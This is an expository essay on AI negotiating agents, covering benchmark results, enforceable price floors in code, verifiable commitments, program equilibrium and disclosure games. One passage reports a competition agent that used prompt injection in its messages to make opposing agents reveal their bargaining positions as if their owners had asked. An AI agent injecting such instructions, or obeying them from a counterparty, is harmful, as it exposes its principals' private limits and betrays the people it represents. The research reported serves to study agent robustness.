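An agent can keep its limit and still get a worse deal because of what its opponent writes. In *TERMS-Bench*, the opponent's messages carried cues about its attitude in some conditions and not in others, but the cues never changed the price the opponent had already chosen. All 13 models did worse with informative cues than without them. The loss ranged from 0.9% to 6.3% of the bargaining range, though for four models it was too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to agents conceding too much to warm messages and reacting badly to pressure. When they repeated the test with real product prices, the effect shrank for every model they retested, perhaps because the agents could rely on a known reference price.

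The limits in an agent's prompt can also leak. Zhu and colleagues told their buyers not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it early when the seller asked. Some sellers then quoted prices near the budget, even above the retail price, and the buyers paid, so the limit also worked as a target. Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price within the budget. The average discount differed by almost 9 points between the budgets that produced the largest and smallest discounts.

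The largest experiment held the weights fixed. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents over the sale of a chair, a lease or a job offer. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini with a little randomness, so the differences came almost entirely from the prompts. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often but claimed less value in them, while agents with more dominant prompts claimed more. People chose what to write, so other features of their prompts may explain part of these correlations.

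The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, sending messages with instructions that opposing networks followed as if they came from their owners. These instructions got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then proposed terms worse for the agent than those it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with.

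Vaccaro and colleagues did not measure how often agents broke their floors, but their results still bear on whether a floor measured in tests would hold. The worst message for A's agent will come from someone trying to write it, and ordinary test conversations are unlikely to include anything like it.

### A floor in ten lines of code

Engineers have a simpler way to keep an agent above 70, which is to put a short program between the network and the buyer. Liu and colleagues did something like this to the buyers in their experiment. The surrounding code checked every bid and made the network try again if the bid exceeded the buyer's budget. Their description mentions only bids, but a buyer can also overspend by accepting the seller's price, so a complete program has to check both kinds of move. Here is one for the seller, in the Python language:

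```
 1  FLOOR = 70
 2  def reply(history, offer):
 3      move, price = network(history, offer)
 4      if move == "accept":
 5          price = offer
 6      if move not in ("accept", "propose"):
 7          return ("refuse", None)
 8      if type(price) is not int or price < FLOOR:
 9          return ("refuse", None)
10      return (move, price)
```

The network reads the conversation and the buyer's latest offer, and returns a move and a price. If it accepts, line 5 replaces its price with the buyer's actual offer, so the network can't accept 40 while reporting 75. Lines 7 and 9 refuse. Only line 10 can make a deal, and the program reaches it only if line 8 has found that the price is a whole number of at least 70. No line changes the price after that check.

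This argument takes one paragraph and covers every conversation, because it assumes nothing about the network except that it returns data and cannot alter the program. The claim proved is

∀W, ∀m, ∀r: the program with weights W never accepts or proposes a price below 70

The claim holds for all weights, including random ones, so it is not a fact about the committed weights. A therefore doesn't need to publish a fingerprint or prove anything about its network in zero knowledge. The code around the network is the filter that Melo and colleagues described, with a judge function that compares two numbers. Searching a network for a bad input is hard in general, but it is unnecessary here because the claim holds however the network behaves.

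The program does not settle everything B might ask about A's agent.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The program never accepts or proposes a price below 70 | Proved for all weights |
| The network never tries to sell below 70 | Not proved, and possibly false |
| The agent sells at 75 if B offers it | Not proved, but one run would prove that it does so in one conversation |
| A would rather leave than take 65 | Not proved, and false if A's alternative is worth 50 |

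B also has to know that A's agent runs this program. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an obstacle for any scheme in which agents share source code, and add that the code may reveal private information. They suggest a modular design that exposes the code governing the strategy and keeps the private information elsewhere. The ten lines fit that design because A can publish them and keep the network secret.

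*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy, 2026) uses trusted hardware to show which code is running. At the start of the talks, each side's hardware reports a hash of its code, and the other side compares it with a public registry. The floor can stay hidden. Each party declares a private range of acceptable prices, and with every offer its agent sends a zero-knowledge proof that the price lies inside the range. Before the talks start, a joint computation on encrypted limits shows both sides only whether their ranges overlap. This check would have helped the buyer who was about to leave because it thought A's floor was 80.

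Roy's is a single-author system paper, and its figures, such as 80 milliseconds to generate a proof on a fast device, come from its own tests. The proof shows only that an offer falls within the range A declared, and A can declare any range it likes. If B may repeat the overlap check with a different limit each time, seven checks are enough to find A's floor among the 101 possible prices.

### What the program leaves open

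The ten-line program limits one number in one channel. The network could sell at 70 and promise a refund of 20 by email, if it has an email tool. The program prevents such promises in its own channel by sending the buyer no free text, but most real negotiations need text. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the agents wrote ordinary messages, and GPT-4o read them to decide whether they had made a deal and at what price. A program that enforced a floor in such talks would depend on GPT-4o's reading, and "GPT-4o never misreads a price" is again a universal claim about a large network. Deals with several terms raise a similar problem. The lease and the job offer in the competition involved trade-offs between terms, so a floor there would need a correct formula for the value of a whole package.

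A could also change the program or bypass it, as the investor in the patent dispute could with its network. Suppose A's alternative is worth 50, its program refuses B's offer of 65, and the talks end. A is then 15 worse off than if it had accepted, so A's manager has a good reason to call B and take the offer. If B expects the call, the floor has no effect on what B offers.

A could make the floor more credible by making such a call expensive. If A deposits 20 with a third party and forfeits it on any sale to B below 70, then selling at 69 gains A 19 over its alternative but costs it 20, so no price below 70 is worth taking. The deposit, rather than the program, then commits A to the floor, and it works only if the third party finds out about the sale.

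Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments of this kind, where others can detect a breach by watching what the players do. One type is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. A floor is an example, since it is a promise not to sell at certain prices. They argue that courts and other outside enforcers can hardly enforce a promise unless they can detect a breach. Detecting a sale below the floor doesn't require looking inside the network, committee or person that makes the decisions. If A promised to value the machine at 70, a breach would be undetectable, because no sale or refusal reveals what A values. However, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for commitments that leave every player better off, and a floor that one seller sets for itself usually leaves the buyer worse off.

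Finally, A chooses the number in line 1. A seller whose alternative is worth 20 can write FLOOR = 70 as easily as one whose alternative is worth 65. B learns from a verified program what A has bound itself to do, but must guess why A chose that floor.

If A can't undo the floor, B can learn something from it, because a high floor is riskier for a weak seller. Suppose B can pay only 60. A seller with an alternative worth 65 loses nothing by refusing, while a seller with an alternative worth 20 gives up a gain of as much as 40. Weak sellers therefore have more reason to avoid high floors, which makes a high floor a costly signal in Fearon's sense. But if everyone expects B to pay up to 80, the risk is small and both sellers may choose 70. B then can't tell them apart, although it still has to pay 70 to either.

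### Programs that read each other

A fixed floor can also prevent a deal that both sides want. Say A's alternative is worth 50 and B would pay up to 80. If A's program refuses anything below 70 and B's refuses to pay more than 60, they will never trade. Programs can avoid this if they can read each other's code, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004 as program equilibrium.

His example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. His program, as DiGiovanni and Clifton describe it, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a different program because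 the other player's program would then defect.

The same device works for prices. Both parties could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, trade at 65. Otherwise, if selling, take no less than 70, and if buying, pay no more than 60." If both use it, each gains 15. If B switches to another program, it pays at least 70, and if A switches, it receives at most 60, so either would gain at most 10 by switching. Neither wants to switch, and the incompatible limits are never used.

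Comparing text is brittle, since one extra space makes two programs count as different. A more flexible program, due to Caspar Oesterheld, cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The small probability keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever. But this program has to run its opponent, so if the opponent's decision comes from a neural network, it needs the network's weights.

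Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain that weights are hard for another agent to read because there are millions of them, they have no obvious structure, and different weights can produce the same behaviour. They therefore write each agent's strategy as source code and have a language model read the opponent's code and write a response. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a small grid world where agents gather food together, but it gives up certainty because the language model can misread the code.

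The price program's limits hold whichever network it is used with, so it needs neither the weights nor a language model. It does need a shared text, which the two agents' developers have to agree on in advance.

Training can also build a floor into the weights. Liu and colleagues told their seller never to sell at a loss, but it followed that rule reliably only after training that penalised breaches. DiGiovanni and Clifton remark that commitments may be implicit in a network's parameters, and doubt that independently trained agents will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Publishing a floor may not solve this problem. If A's program contains the line FLOOR = 50 but training has left the network unwilling to sell below 70, B will read the code and offer 55, and A will refuse.

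## How bargaining changes when only some facts can be proved

If A can prove how capable its agent is, B learns something even when A proves nothing. How much B can infer from A's silence depends on which claims A could have proved and which of those A would have wanted to prove.

### Why silence counts against a party

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers. The seller may be as vague as it likes but can't lie. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5 and buyers pay more for a product they think is better. A seller with quality 5 proves it, because buyers would otherwise assume the product is average. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most quality 4, so a seller with quality 4 gains by proving that. The same reasoning applies to quality 3 and then to quality 2. Only a seller with quality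 1 has nothing to gain, so buyers read silence as quality 1, and every seller's quality becomes known. Economists call this unravelling.

Fearon's announcements had no such effect because every type of party could make them. Here a seller with quality 3 can't make the same statement as a seller with quality 4.

The argument holds only if every type can prove what it is, buyers know this, and every type gains from a better estimate. Each condition can fail for an AI agent.

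### Five levels and proofs of "at least k"

Suppose an agent's capability has one of five equally likely levels, and its owner can prove only statements of the form "at least k". The owner of a level-4 agent can prove "at least 4" or any lower minimum, but not "at most 4". After seeing a statement, B estimates the agent's level as the average level of the agents whose owners would make that statement.

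If agents want to look strong, B can learn every agent's exact level from proofs of minimum levels alone. A level-5 agent proves "at least 5". A level-4 agent proves "at least 4", and B infers that its level is exactly 4 because a level-5 agent would have proved more. The same reasoning applies at each lower level.

If agents want to look weak, the proofs are useless. A level-1 agent can prove only "at least 1", which is true of every agent and so gives B no more information than silence. Suppose that "at least 2" led B to a lower estimate than silence did. Then every agent at level 2 or above would prove something rather than stay silent, so B would take a silent agent to be level 1. But B's estimate after "at least 2" can't be below 2, so silence would lead to the lower estimate, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to every other statement, so B's estimate stays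 at 3 whatever the agents prove.

If B lets an agent into its files only when it estimates the agent's level at 2 or below, it turns away agents of all five levels. Levels 1 and 2 would get in if they could prove "at most 2", but they can't solve this by agreeing on a signal among themselves. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) tests an equilibrium by asking whether some group of types could announce a joint change that benefits every member, when the other side correctly anticipates who will join. Levels 1 and 2 would benefit, but levels 3 to 5 can send any message that levels 1 and 2 can, and would join too.

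Under the general rule in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014), every agent's type can be revealed only if each type has its own provable statement, and no other type that could prove that statement would gain by being mistaken for it. When all agents want to look strong, each type needs a statement that no weaker type can prove, such as "at least k". Agents that want to look weak need "at most k" instead.

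### What each party wants to prove

The five-level example treats capability as one fact, but a party may want to exaggerate it in a dispute and understate it when asking for access. The table makes the same distinction for the other facts that matter in bargaining. No published study rates these claims side by side, so the last column is a judgment based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

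| Fact | What the party wants to prove | Shape of the claim | Provable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, to get a better deal | Its agent can do a task, or solves at least a given share of tasks | Existential, or average | Yes for small networks, but slow and expensive for large ones |
| Capability, to reassure | Its agent cannot break into B's systems | Universal | Not for large networks, apart from narrow claims such as "it cannot store this whole random file" |
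| Costs | A fight would take little from it | Usually not about the weights | Not from the weights |
| Resolve | Its agent never gives in, whatever B says | Universal | Not for large networks, and the stake's value to the principal is not in the weights |
| Walk-away point, to get a better deal | Its agent never sells below 70 | Universal | Not for a large network, but yes for a short program around it |
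| Walk-away point, to save a deal | Its agent would sell at 60 | Existential | Yes, with one run |
| Commitments | It has bound itself never to sell below 70 | Universal, plus a claim about the party's conduct | Yes for the program, but not that the party won't bypass it |

A party trying to impress B with its agent's skill wants to prove a lower bound on that skill, which is the kind of bound that can be proved. Harmlessness, firmness and a high floor are all claims about every input, so agents in these rows have the same problem as the level-1 agent that wants to look weak.

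So if proofs about large networks took little compute, they would remove some causes of conflict but not others. Proofs of capability could help when the two sides disagree about who would win, but not when one side is unsure how much the other would lose by fighting.

### When a party would rather not prove its exact position

Unravelling can also fail when parties can prove anything true about themselves. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases in which the other side responds to full disclosure by taking the whole gain from the trade. If a buyer proves the highest price it would pay and the seller then makes a final offer, the seller will ask for that price.

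A buyer can gain more by proving a range for its limit than by proving the exact number. Suppose B's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and A, which has no other use for its machine, makes one final offer. With no information, A's best price is 50, so a buyer with a limit of 40 doesn't buy. If that buyer proves that its limit is exactly 40, A charges 40 and the buyer gains nothing. If it proves only that its limit is at most 50, A's best price is 25, and the buyer gains 15. A gains too, because without any proof it would have sold nothing to this buyer. Buyers with limits above 50 can't give this proof, and they still pay 50.

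A zero-knowledge proof could be this vague, but it would have to be about the buyer's finances rather than its agent's weights. A spending cap in the code around the agent would not prove the buyer's limit, because a buyer with a limit of 90 could install the same cap.

The outcome is also hard to predict. Ali and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, voluntary disclosure can lead in equilibrium to almost any outcome the informed party could have reached by committing in advance to a rule about what it would reveal. In their application to insurance, some of these outcomes leave the customer worse off than if she could disclose nothing.

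Disclosure can also stop early when the other side has only a few possible responses (Titova and Zhang, 2025, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*). Suppose B hires an agent only if it estimates the agent's level at 4 or more. If agents at levels 3, 4 and 5 all prove only "at least 3", B estimates 4 and hires them all, so those at levels 4 and 5 have no reason to prove more. If B is sceptical and reads "at least 3" as exactly 3, they have to prove more to be hired, and this is also an equilibrium. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows that when the other side has finitely many options, one setting can support full disclosure, a great deal of withholding, and outcomes in between. A price, which B can adjust by small amounts, therefore draws out more information than a yes-or-no decision.

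### What economists know about partial proof

Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, took the list of provable statements as given and looked for conditions under which all private information is revealed. In one of their examples, as Hagenbach and colleagues describe it, firms make the same product and don't know each other's production costs. A firm earns less when its competitors think its costs are high, so it wants to prove that its costs are at most some amount k. In another example, which DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) cite in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a firm stays silent because disclosure would give away a secret technology.

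Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont asked in 1986 what a rule-writer can achieve when participants can lie only in certain ways. Their central condition, the nested range condition, requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. When it holds, the rule-writer loses nothing by considering only rules under which everyone reports truthfully. Proofs of "at least k" satisfy it because an agent can pass for any level below its own.

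This doesn't help B decide whom to let into its files. A level-5 agent can do anything a level-1 agent can to get in, so no rule based on these proofs can give a level-1 agent a better chance than a level-5 agent. B could make the level matter less by holding the talks on a separate machine.

Ronald Dye in 1985 and Hyun Song Shin in 1994 studied cases where the other side doesn't know whether a party has any proof to offer. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme in this literature is that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence a party has is uncertain and the party can't prove that it lacks evidence. The paper describes a model by Asher Wolinsky in which a party may disclose any number up to its true one, which is the "at least k" proof. It also describes a model by Shin in which the evidence is a set of good and bad signals, and the party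 may show any selection of them. Shin's model fits an owner who has tested its agent privately and reveals only the successes.

### When the proof may be missing for technical reasons

An honest owner can have several reasons for offering no proof. Proofs for large networks take so long that the owner may not finish one before the talks end. A company that rents its network from a supplier doesn't hold the weights and can't prove anything about them unless the supplier helps. The agent's harness may also call an outside service that no proof covers.

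To apply Dye's argument to the five-level example, suppose agents want to look strong, but only half the agents at each level have working proof software. That makes ten equally likely cases, five with the software and five without. The five agents without it are silent, and their levels add up to 15. Agents at levels 1 and 2 with the software also stay silent, which adds 3. B's estimate of a silent agent's level is therefore 18/7, or about 2.6. Agents with the software do better by proving their level if it is 3 or above and by staying silent if it is 1 or 2, so no agent gains by changing its choice.

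| Share of agents without working proof software | B's estimate after silence | Agents that hide behind silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None (level 1 gains nothing by hiding) |
| One in ten | about 1.7 | Level 1 |
| Half | about 2.6 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| All | 3 | None (nobody can prove anything) |

When half the agents lack proof software, a level-5 agent without it looks like a level-1 agent that has it. B will offer the level-5 agent terms that suit a much weaker party, and the agent may refuse them and fight. As the software spreads, a weak agent finds it harder to hide, but a strong agent that still lacks it gets worse offers than before.

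When an agent proves anything about its network, it also shows that its proof software works. If it proves that its network has 7 billion weights and then offers no proof of capability, B can no longer attribute the missing proof to technical trouble. A weak agent therefore has a reason to prove nothing, even on harmless points. This is an inference from Dye's model, which does not consider AI agents.

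Sometimes the owner has no evidence because it never ran the tests. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives conditions under which a party that chooses what to find out discloses everything it learns, even though it can't prove every true statement.

An agent's failure to offer a proof is much weaker evidence when the claim is universal, such as a claim that the agent is harmless. Suppose B thinks an agent is as likely to be harmless as dangerous, and that only 5% of harmless agents have a certificate short enough to check. A dangerous agent never has one. If the agent offers no certificate, B's probability that it is harmless falls from 50% to 0.475/0.975, or about 49%. Because B's estimate barely changes, a dangerous agent loses very little by failing to prove that it is safe.

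### Disclosing only to a party that has committed itself

Proving strength can also reveal something the other side could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton built their theory of conditional disclosure around such a case, which they adapted from a model by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar.

Country A's army is either strong, with a 0.6 chance of winning a war against B, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. (The numbers are illustrative.) B thinks the two equally likely, and war would cost each side 0.1. A strong A accepts any share of at least 0.5, and a weak A any share of at least 0.2. If B offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when A is weak and gets 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war when A is strong, for an average of 0.55. So B offers 0.2, and they fight whenever A is strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton's condition for this is that B's probability of facing a strong army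 is below

(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c_A + c_B)

where p_S and p_W are the strong and weak armies' chances of winning. Here the limit is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

A could invite B's inspectors to see that its army is strong. But A also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would learn which. Suppose that in a surprise attack on the weak point, B would gain 0.1 and A would lose 0.2, but that B would lose 0.15 if it attacked the other place. B won't attack on a guess, but it will attack once it knows. If A is strong and lets the inspectors in, it will get a settlement of 0.5 and then lose 0.2 in the attack, leaving it with 0.3. It would get 0.5 by fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out.

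A can also disclose conditionally, admitting the inspectors only if B has bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to give A a share equal to its chance of winning. A strong A then gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, each 0.1 more than it would get from a war. A weak A gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. With these numbers B's average is still 0.55, but a slightly smaller share for A would leave both sides better off than before.

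This deal requires the inspection, because a weak A that only had to state its strength would claim to be strong and collect 0.6.

### The folk theorem

In game theory, a folk theorem is a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be stable when players can punish anyone who departs from an agreed plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove one for players who can base both their actions and their disclosures on what the others have committed to.

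Each player j has a type t_j, which contains its private information, and t is the list of all types. Player j's payoff is u_j(t, a) when the players take actions a. A joint plan μ(·|t) specifies everyone's actions for each list of types and may use a shared random signal. Let x_j(t_j) be player j's expected payoff when its type is t_j. The theorem has two conditions.

1. **Feasible.** Some joint plan μ produces these payoffs, so that x_j(t_j) = E[u_j(t, μ(·|t)) | t_j] for every player and type.
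2. **Individually rational.** For each player j, the others have a punishment τ_−j, which may depend on their own types but not on j's, such that for every type t_j

x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, (a_j, τ_−j)) | t_j]

Under the second condition, each player gets at least as much from the plan as it would from its best response to the punishment, chosen without knowing the others' types. The theorem is that a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when it meets both conditions. This includes every efficient outcome that meets them. An outcome is efficient if no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

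To prove it, DiGiovanni and Clifton have each player submit a commitment device, which chooses the player's action and disclosures after checking the other players' devices. The agreed device discloses its owner's type to each player who also submitted it. If everyone did, it carries out its owner's part of the plan μ. If player j submitted something else, the others' devices still disclose to one another, but they disclose nothing to j and punish j. By the second condition, no player can gain by submitting a different device. Because each device checks which devices the others submitted, A doesn't get stuck waiting for B to commit while B waits for A to disclose.

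These devices cooperate only with the exact devices agreed on. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's program, which simulates its opponent and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Their version also checks whether the other players disclose their types. A player can gain at most ū((1 − ε)^−2 − 1) by using a different program, where ū is the highest payoff in the game. With ε = 0.01 and ū = 1, that is about 0.02.

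DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that all of this requires players to inspect one another and bind themselves far more firmly than present institutions or AI systems can. They offer the theorem as an ideal standard for bargaining without a trusted third party.

### If agents can prove only lower bounds

The theorem assumes that every player can disclose its exact type. An AI agent today can at best prove lower bounds on its capability, so it matters how much of the result depends on that assumption.

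The example of the two countries still holds when only some facts can be proved. A strong A needs to prove only that its chance of winning is at least 0.6, and a zero-knowledge proof could do this without revealing the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that conditional disclosure is unnecessary if A can reveal its strength separately. B would then offer 0.5, A would accept, and there would be no war. But A would get only what a war would have given it, so it would still benefit from a conditional deal that pays 0.6.

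The punishments survive as well, at least between two players, because the punisher doesn't need to know the other side's type.

The weaker proofs restrict which plans the players can agree on. DiGiovanni and Clifton do not analyse this case, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. If players can prove nothing, a plan is stable only if no type would gain by posing as any other type. With five levels, there are 20 such conditions, one for each pair of a true level and a false one. If players can prove their exact type, all 20 disappear. If they can prove only "at least k", a level-2 agent can't pose as level 4, but a level-4 agent can still pose as level 2, so only the ten conditions against posing as a weaker agent remain.

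Plans that reward proven strength can therefore still work, including those that divide a stake according to each side's chance of winning. A plan that gives weaker agents something stronger ones also want will fail. Suppose A and B agree that A's agent may enter B's files if its level is 2 or below, and must otherwise work on a separate machine. A level-5 agent can prove "at least 2", offer no further proof and enter the files. B can't prevent this by making its own promises conditional, because A's proof is true.

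Conditional disclosure is still useful when revealing a lower bound would put the agent at a disadvantage. For example, if A proves by the method of Cuéllar and colleagues that it has an exploit against a program, B may repair that program. A could instead withhold the proof until B commits to a second program that checks the proof and, if it is valid, immediately makes an offer that binds B. B's staff could still repair the flaw once they learned of it, but A would already have the offer.
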